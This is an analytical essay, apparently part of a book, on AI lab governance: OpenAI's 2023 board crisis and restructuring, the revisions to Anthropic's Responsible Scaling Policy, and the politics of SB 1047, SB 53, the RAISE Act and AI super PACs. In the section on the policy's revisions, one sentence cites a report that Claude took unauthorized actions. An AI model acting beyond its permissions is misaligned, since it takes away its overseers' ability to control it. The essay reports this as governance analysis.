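Around noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Altman by video call that he was fired. They took Brockman off the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They accused Altman in a public statement of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft had almost no warning. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

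On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. That reassured customers but left employees with no explanation for it. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Many employees had expected the sale to make them rich within weeks, and it was now in doubt.

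Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That evening the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Reuters reported that the directors had also asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and that he declined. The race models supported merging two leading teams, but the directors proposed it in the middle of a crisis, when they had little left to offer.

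By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them, and soon promised to match their pay. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories accused the directors of telling executives that destroying the company might be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the directors' legal duty, but a disastrous thing to tell people whose savings were in the company.

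Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The share sale later went ahead at the $86 billion valuation.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

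In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's self-governance, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called on governments to regulate. Since they had run the safeguard themselves, this is about as direct an admission as anyone making the institutional criticism could hope for. But it also shifts the blame from their own decisions to the incentives around them.

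A rival explanation is that the old board handled the dismissal badly. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review it, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. Taylor and Summers cited these findings in their reply to Toner and McCauley. The new board had an obvious interest in a conclusion that let everyone move on, and outsiders have seen only the summary, but the old board's omissions are hard to dispute.

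The directors had reasons for secrecy. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors, using material from Murati. He had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the problem disappear. Toner later said the board had been troubled by learning of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and by inaccurate information Altman had given them about safety processes. Altman had also objected to a paper she co-wrote that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. The staff learned none of this during the five days when it might have changed some minds.

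A fuller explanation might have kept Sutskever and Murati on the board's side, and some of the staff with them, but no amount of preparation would have changed what Microsoft could offer. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but employees could leave at any time, and Microsoft already supplied the computers and had a license to the technology. Most of what made OpenAI valuable could therefore have moved to a competitor in a few weeks, and the directors would have controlled only what remained.

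The employees had reasons besides money to want Altman back. Many admired him, and they had heard no case against him. But the share sale gave them a large and immediate financial reason, and nothing in the nonprofit structure gave them a comparable reason to side with the board. The people who designed that structure around the mission seem to have assumed that legal authority was enough. The episode is weaker evidence about how staff would respond in a case that never arose, in which a board tells them that a particular model is dangerous, shows them why, and orders the company not to release it.

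### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit parent would own shares in it but lose control. Some of OpenAI's funding depended on the change. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and the Japanese company SoftBank could cut a larger investment if the change was not complete by the end of 2025.

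Former employees and nonprofit groups urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to intervene. After talks with both officials, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it carried out a revised plan in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. It received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee of the foundation can stop a release.

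Formally, the directors can still do what they tried to do in 2023. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the plan took effect, and the foundation's wealth now depends on the share price. Removing the cap also makes winning the race more valuable to investors, and employees can still leave. The nonprofit kept its control because two public officials had the power to take OpenAI to court, which supports Toner and McCauley's view that companies need an outside enforcer.

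### Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to pause

In a responsible scaling policy, a company says in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when one appears. The policy does not depend on a board overruling the management. Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy on 19 September that year.

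Anthropic borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own. Anthropic would then need stronger safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

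The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so a model that passed with the full buffer would still be below the threshold at the next test, after growing fourfold. If a model developed dangerous capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

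Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, became the policy's most energetic defender. In his October 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*, he argued that a demand to pause has to specify what would end it, and that a scaling policy does so. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would stop, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. He pointed out that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause, and cited Anthropic's promise to work out the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3.

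Christiano defended the idea more cautiously that autumn. He would have preferred a global pause enforced by governments if the world were united around reducing catastrophic risk. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, since some companies would not adopt them and nobody would supervise those that did. But he thought good policies would reduce risk considerably and make regulation more likely. He was not a neutral observer. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists him among the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Zachary Robinson, now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also one of the five.

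### Who marks the work

Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them, judged the results and could amend the standard. The thresholds also left much to judgment. A model crossed the early threshold for autonomy if it could complete at least half of a set of tasks at least 10% of the time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected in *Responsible Scaling* that such a score was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. It wanted thresholds defined by the risk itself, such as an added 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe. Those thresholds would make the goal clearer but would be even harder to measure against.

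The changelog in the latest policies shows how Anthropic used its power to amend them. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in time, which Hubinger had used to answer the critic. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company said that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, not from a few employees stealing it. That argument is reasonable, but a company can usually find a reasonable argument against a requirement it finds hard to meet, and nobody outside Anthropic had to accept this one.

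The policy did change what the company did, though. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy. Classifiers slow systems down and annoy customers with false alarms, so many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. Karnofsky is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks in some form.

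### What replaced the promise

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not regard as binding. Every three to six months, it will also publish a Risk Report that covers some models it uses only internally. The policy now recommends that the whole industry defend models against theft by governments, which the old version implied Anthropic would manage alone.

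The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
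| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

In the third situation, Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Report why it is going ahead, how its precautions compare with its rivals', and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. At any level of capability, Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it would cost Anthropic no more, though not necessarily to delay while it does so.

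The promise about a lead is close to what a leader in the 2013 race model would do anyway. A written promise may still help a real company, whose sales staff would prefer to use the lead to win customers. But it applies only while Anthropic believes that the lead is significant, and a close race, the dangerous case in the model, falls in the bottom row of the table. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists the appendix.

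### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Second, the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND considers the strictest level of security against hostile states unachievable at present, and thinks it would probably require help from the national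 security services.

In the policy itself, Anthropic puts competition first among its reasons. It describes a collective-action problem in which, if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. In remarks to Time quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

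Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had argued for it since February 2025, gives a different account. He says the main purpose was to correct flaws in the design, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his central goals. He quotes METR's original proposal, which allowed a company to keep scaling if its rivals did and it had tried everything else, provided it openly admitted that this was no longer safe. He also repeats that he does not regard the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

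Anthropic therefore justifies its policy by describing a collective-action problem that Karnofsky, the policy's main author, does not think the companies face. Both arguments lead to the same conclusion about a unilateral pause, but they suggest different remedies. If developers do face a collective-action problem, a verifiable agreement would help all of them, and Anthropic ought to be working hard to get one. If Karnofsky is right, some rivals would refuse to sign, and only a government could make them slow down.

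His most valuable testimony is about the tests. Anthropic's leaders thought that its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe that this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments. The pressure is still what the institutional criticism predicts, because a company has more reason to avoid a finding the more that finding would harm the company.

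Anthropic responded mostly by reducing the consequences of the finding, rather than by giving the judgment to somebody else. The new policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot assess it. Karnofsky would like regular reviews sooner, and says that a review of the first Risk Report was already under way. Part of the difficulty is finding a reviewer without ties to the company. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to check the company's work.

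CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) notes that the announcement came in the same week as a confrontation with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, which led some readers to suspect a connection. An unnamed source in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* denied one, and the denial is plausible given the year of internal argument that Karnofsky describes.

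### How critics responded

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Shakeel Hashim was harsher in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He argued that "will not" would be more accurate wherever Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to something alone. Kaplan told him that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose its credibility to talk about risk. Hashim accepted this logic on its own terms, but saw the change as an admission that voluntary commitments do not work.

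Much of the anger was about how firmly Anthropic's staff had described the old promise. Mowshowitz collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the company could not back out of the policy. He still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that he and others had made the promise sound much firmer than it was, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Habryka and Thomas both acknowledge that Karnofsky had been more careful, though commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reminded him that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

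Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 against talk of an AI race, made the more serious accusation that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. If the last part is true, the promise did harm even though nobody ever had to keep it. Thomas replied that the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Christiano's 2023 defense supports Thomas, and so do the laws that now require safety frameworks. But those laws require companies to publish and follow plans, and by Karnofsky's account none comes close to requiring a pause.

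Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later mostly accepted it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they suggest that it could easily have promised a minimum budget for the roadmap. They worry more that other companies will follow Anthropic in dropping the promise without also adopting the new reports.

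Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticized the industry, had expected nothing from Anthropic and so was not disappointed when it amended its core safety principle. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" and criticizes its policies for focusing from the start on future catastrophes instead of the errors and misuse of current chatbots.

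### From unilateral to conditional

Anthropic can answer that it has done what it should under its critics' own theory. In the two-company table, a conditional commitment can work where a unilateral one fails, and the signatories of the 2023 pause letter did not ask any company to stop alone.

The old policy's commitments were already conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas under version 3.0 it begins with weaker ones and will add more if rivals are careful or far behind.

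That matters because Anthropic will rarely know what its rivals are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four close competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that their model is safe. The chance that all four can is only 41 percent, and one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Karnofsky defends this arrangement by arguing that the opposite rule, to pause unless rivals prove themselves safe, could force the company into a costly stop that nobody thinks is useful. He also says that the appendix is meant to signal intentions, not to solve a coordination problem.

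Rivals can neither check when the promise applies nor be confident that Anthropic will keep it, so the new policy lacks what a conditional commitment needs to work. Anthropic alone decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it has just shown that it will rewrite a commitment before keeping it becomes burdensome. OpenAI or Google would therefore be unwise to slow down in reliance on the promise.

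The revision reflects worst on those who presented the pause as settled. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to stop, but by April 2026 Habryka's prediction market on the question stood near zero. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could afford. It withdrew the more expensive promise before having to act on it, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it.

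Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) does report limited pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic after security incidents that summer. Anthropic says in its recommendations to the industry that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. Those third parties would need authority over every frontier developer, including those that have signed no commitments, and only governments could grant it.

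## 2019 to mid-2026: from expert advice to lobbying and elections

Effective altruists who wanted governments to act on AI began by offering expertise and for several years mostly stayed out of public campaigns. They paid for research in Washington and helped place technical people in government offices. In 2024 a group with EA funding helped write a major bill, and by 2026 a political network with similar aims, run by party veterans, was spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

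### Experts for Washington

In early 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on new technologies and national security, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, was among its founding staff. CSET worked largely on questions that officials already cared about, such as where China's AI researchers had trained and which countries made the machines that produce advanced chips.

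The case for expert advice is that few people in Congress or the federal agencies understand machine learning, and officials often write rules in a hurry after a shock, when they turn to advisers they already trust. A trusted expert with a workable proposal ready at that moment may achieve more than years of campaigning. Many strategists also feared that AI safety would become a partisan issue, and quiet advice seemed less likely to cause that. But an adviser has little to offer a politician who agrees with the analysis and is afraid of the donors on the other side.

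Export controls are probably the theory's biggest success. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET researchers, including Saif Khan, had identified that equipment as a point where the United States and its allies had unusual leverage, and Khan later joined the National Security Council staff. But Washington was already tightening controls on technology exports before CSET published its main work on chips, so nobody can say how much CSET contributed. Opponents of an AI race object that the controls may convince China that it is in one.

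Advice can also produce policies that do not last. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Politico reported that RAND, which Matheny by then headed, had helped draft the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Because Congress had not passed the order as a law, President Trump could revoke it without a vote, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

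### Politico and the fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One of its founders, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET, and Open Philanthropy was a major early funder. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working at the Defense Department, on the Senate Commerce Committee and elsewhere. The critics he interviewed thought a billionaire's foundation was steering Congress toward speculative disasters and away from bias and other harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that a licensing system, an idea favored by some people who worried about extinction, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which had personal and financial ties to Open Philanthropy.

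Horizon and Open Philanthropy defended the program as nonpartisan. They said that Horizon did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk or give them a policy agenda, and that Open Philanthropy did not direct the fellows' work. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress for half a century, and Politico found two months later that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows there.

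Bordelon showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any of them had changed a bill. Congress passed no licensing law. His reporting did expose a political weakness in the program, which depended on officials trusting its fellows as neutral experts but had one dominant funder with strong opinions about AI. Disclosing this on a website did little good once a reporter could present it as a discovery.

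### SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the movement's first real test of whether a legislature would regulate catastrophic risk. In California, a bill's sponsors are the groups that help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, which works mostly on economic inequality.

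The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required annual outside audits of compliance.

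This design accounted for competition. Wiener said that the rules would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, so a company could not avoid them by moving to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. In the two-company table, this corresponds to a fine that both A and B pay. The rules would not have applied to a Chinese developer that sold nothing in the state.

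Meta, Google, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law might drive engineers and companies away. Defenders of open-weight models objected to holding the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model, because a company cannot control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. The bill would have lifted that responsibility only if whoever modified the model had spent more than $10 million. Some attacks were misleading, such as the warning that developers could go to prison. The early text threatened perjury charges only against those who deliberately lied to the state.

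Wiener removed even that in August, along with a proposed new state agency. He also limited the attorney general to seeking penalties once harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for much of this in July, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it more plainly. The episode is also relevant to whether companies feel trapped in a race, because Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and a year later his company opposed a weaker measure that would have applied to its main American rivals too.

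Opposition from Democrats did more political damage, because Newsom and most Californian legislators are Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and seven other Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Supporters included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the assembly approved it comfortably in August.

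Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models did equal damage. He also objected that it ignored whether a model made important decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

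A determined industry needed to persuade only the governor to stop the bill, and the sponsors' majorities had little influence on the governor's decision. The veto is therefore not evidence that voters or legislators would refuse to regulate AI. Critics who think the movement neglects feasibility can fairly ask why the sponsors had not first won over more of the state's leading Democrats.

### The laws that passed

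Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

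New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. As passed, it barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text much closer to California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
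|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

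SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million. SB 53's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

SB 53 still applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticized regulating models by size. He therefore probably objected to SB 1047 more for its duties and liability than for its threshold. By 2025 the leading companies were already publishing safety policies of the kind SB 53 requires, so the law required little change from them. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, which was milder than outright opposition. The experts' report gave Newsom a reason to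 publicly change his mind, and Congress had passed no law that he could defer to.

A state can now fine a company that ignores its own published plan, which no customer or employee could do before. A company can still change its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons, so California's SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to judge how firmly the states will enforce them. The two laws are mixed evidence on the political criticism, because legislatures passed rules about catastrophic risk that safety groups had asked for, but the groups lost every provision that would have let someone outside the company stop a release.

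Elmore had argued that a bold demand helps people who ask for less, and SB 53 fits her theory quite well. Newsom appointed his experts on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and the same senator carried both bills. Opponents of SB 1047 had won by persuading a single governor, and afterwards many of them wanted federal preemption, meaning a law that would override state laws, so that they would not have to fight in every state.

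### Why influence provokes resistance

In July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, Richard Ngo published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on LessWrong. Ngo, then at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its usual strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members intend. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values of AI systems. They recruit students, prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, and want dangerous research and model weights kept private.

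Each of these can be sensible alone, but Ngo thought that together they make it look to outsiders as if a small group is preparing to control a decisive technology. People strongly resist anyone who appears to want that. He saw this resistance in conspiratorial press coverage, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, and a movement for rapid, open AI development. Explaining one's good intentions does not help much, because people who seek power for its own sake say the same thing.

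He recommended putting more effort into informing the public and into mechanisms that stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI, because he expected evidence of danger to accumulate and competent people to respond to it sensibly.

One answer to Ngo is that every effective movement seeks influence in these ways. Environmental groups raise money, recruit students and place allies in government, and nobody expects them to succeed by having less influence. Another is that financial interest explains the resistance more simply. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and would have fought a costly law whoever had written it. Ngo's advice may also be too slow for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, since they cannot wait for danger to become obvious.

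These answers weaken Ngo's argument but don't refute it. Financial interest explains why investors opposed SB 1047, but not why so many people with nothing at stake were ready to believe the worst about a fellowship program. If Ngo is right about the mechanism, it should also apply to the industry, which was about to seek power much more openly.

### Two political networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund. According to the magazine The Argument, Fairshake threatened politicians who opposed cryptocurrency with a flood of attack ads. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate,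 and both lost. The defeats mattered mostly because other politicians saw them and decided to keep quiet.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. One of its founders, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. Gizmodo reported that Moskovitz and his philanthropic organizations were not funding the early plans for pro-safety super PACs. It would therefore be a stretch to call Public First an effective altruist organization, though it campaigns for much of what EA-backed groups want.

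Public First Action's largest known donor is Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February, the company listed the policies they both supported, including export controls, transparency for frontier developers, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first as money for candidates. The restriction is real but has limited effect, because money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

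Anthropic's position had also moved by the time of the July announcement. In 2024 it had asked Wiener to weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but now it wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR in a report carried by WYSU (2026) that the feud between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A company may want rules for good reasons and also like the thought that its rival would find them harder to follow.

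| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept unless Congress does better |
| Prominent donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
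| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from two 2026 Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report that used Public First's own figure for the group's spending.

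### The Bores primary

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, where the Democratic primary in June 2026 effectively decided the seat. As co-author of the RAISE Act, he was an obvious target for a committee that wanted to make an example of someone. According to Fortune (2026), safety-minded committees spent a total of $19 million to help him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent to defeat him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote without any large sum from an AI company.

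Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Because the seat still went to a supporter of regulation, Bores's defeat did very little harm to the safety side's policy goals. It was also an unclear warning to other politicians, who could conclude either that writing an AI law brings $8 million of attack advertisements or that a rival can adopt the same position and win.

Industry spending also mobilized opponents, as Ngo's theory would predict. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, and its organizers attributed the surge to anger about that spending. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again.

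Public First, a safety group, put nearly a quarter of its spending into one candidate, who lost. The spending may have been worthwhile if it showed other legislators that someone would defend them, but it was an expensive way to do that, and it made safety groups look like a second tech lobby.

### November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The new House members whom Public First supported include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Wiener takes over the San Francisco seat of Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047.

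Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First, with 85 percent of its candidates elected against 59 percent. But a committee can raise its success rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this mattered for Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown, whose defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, returned to the Senate although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. Leading the Future also put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races.

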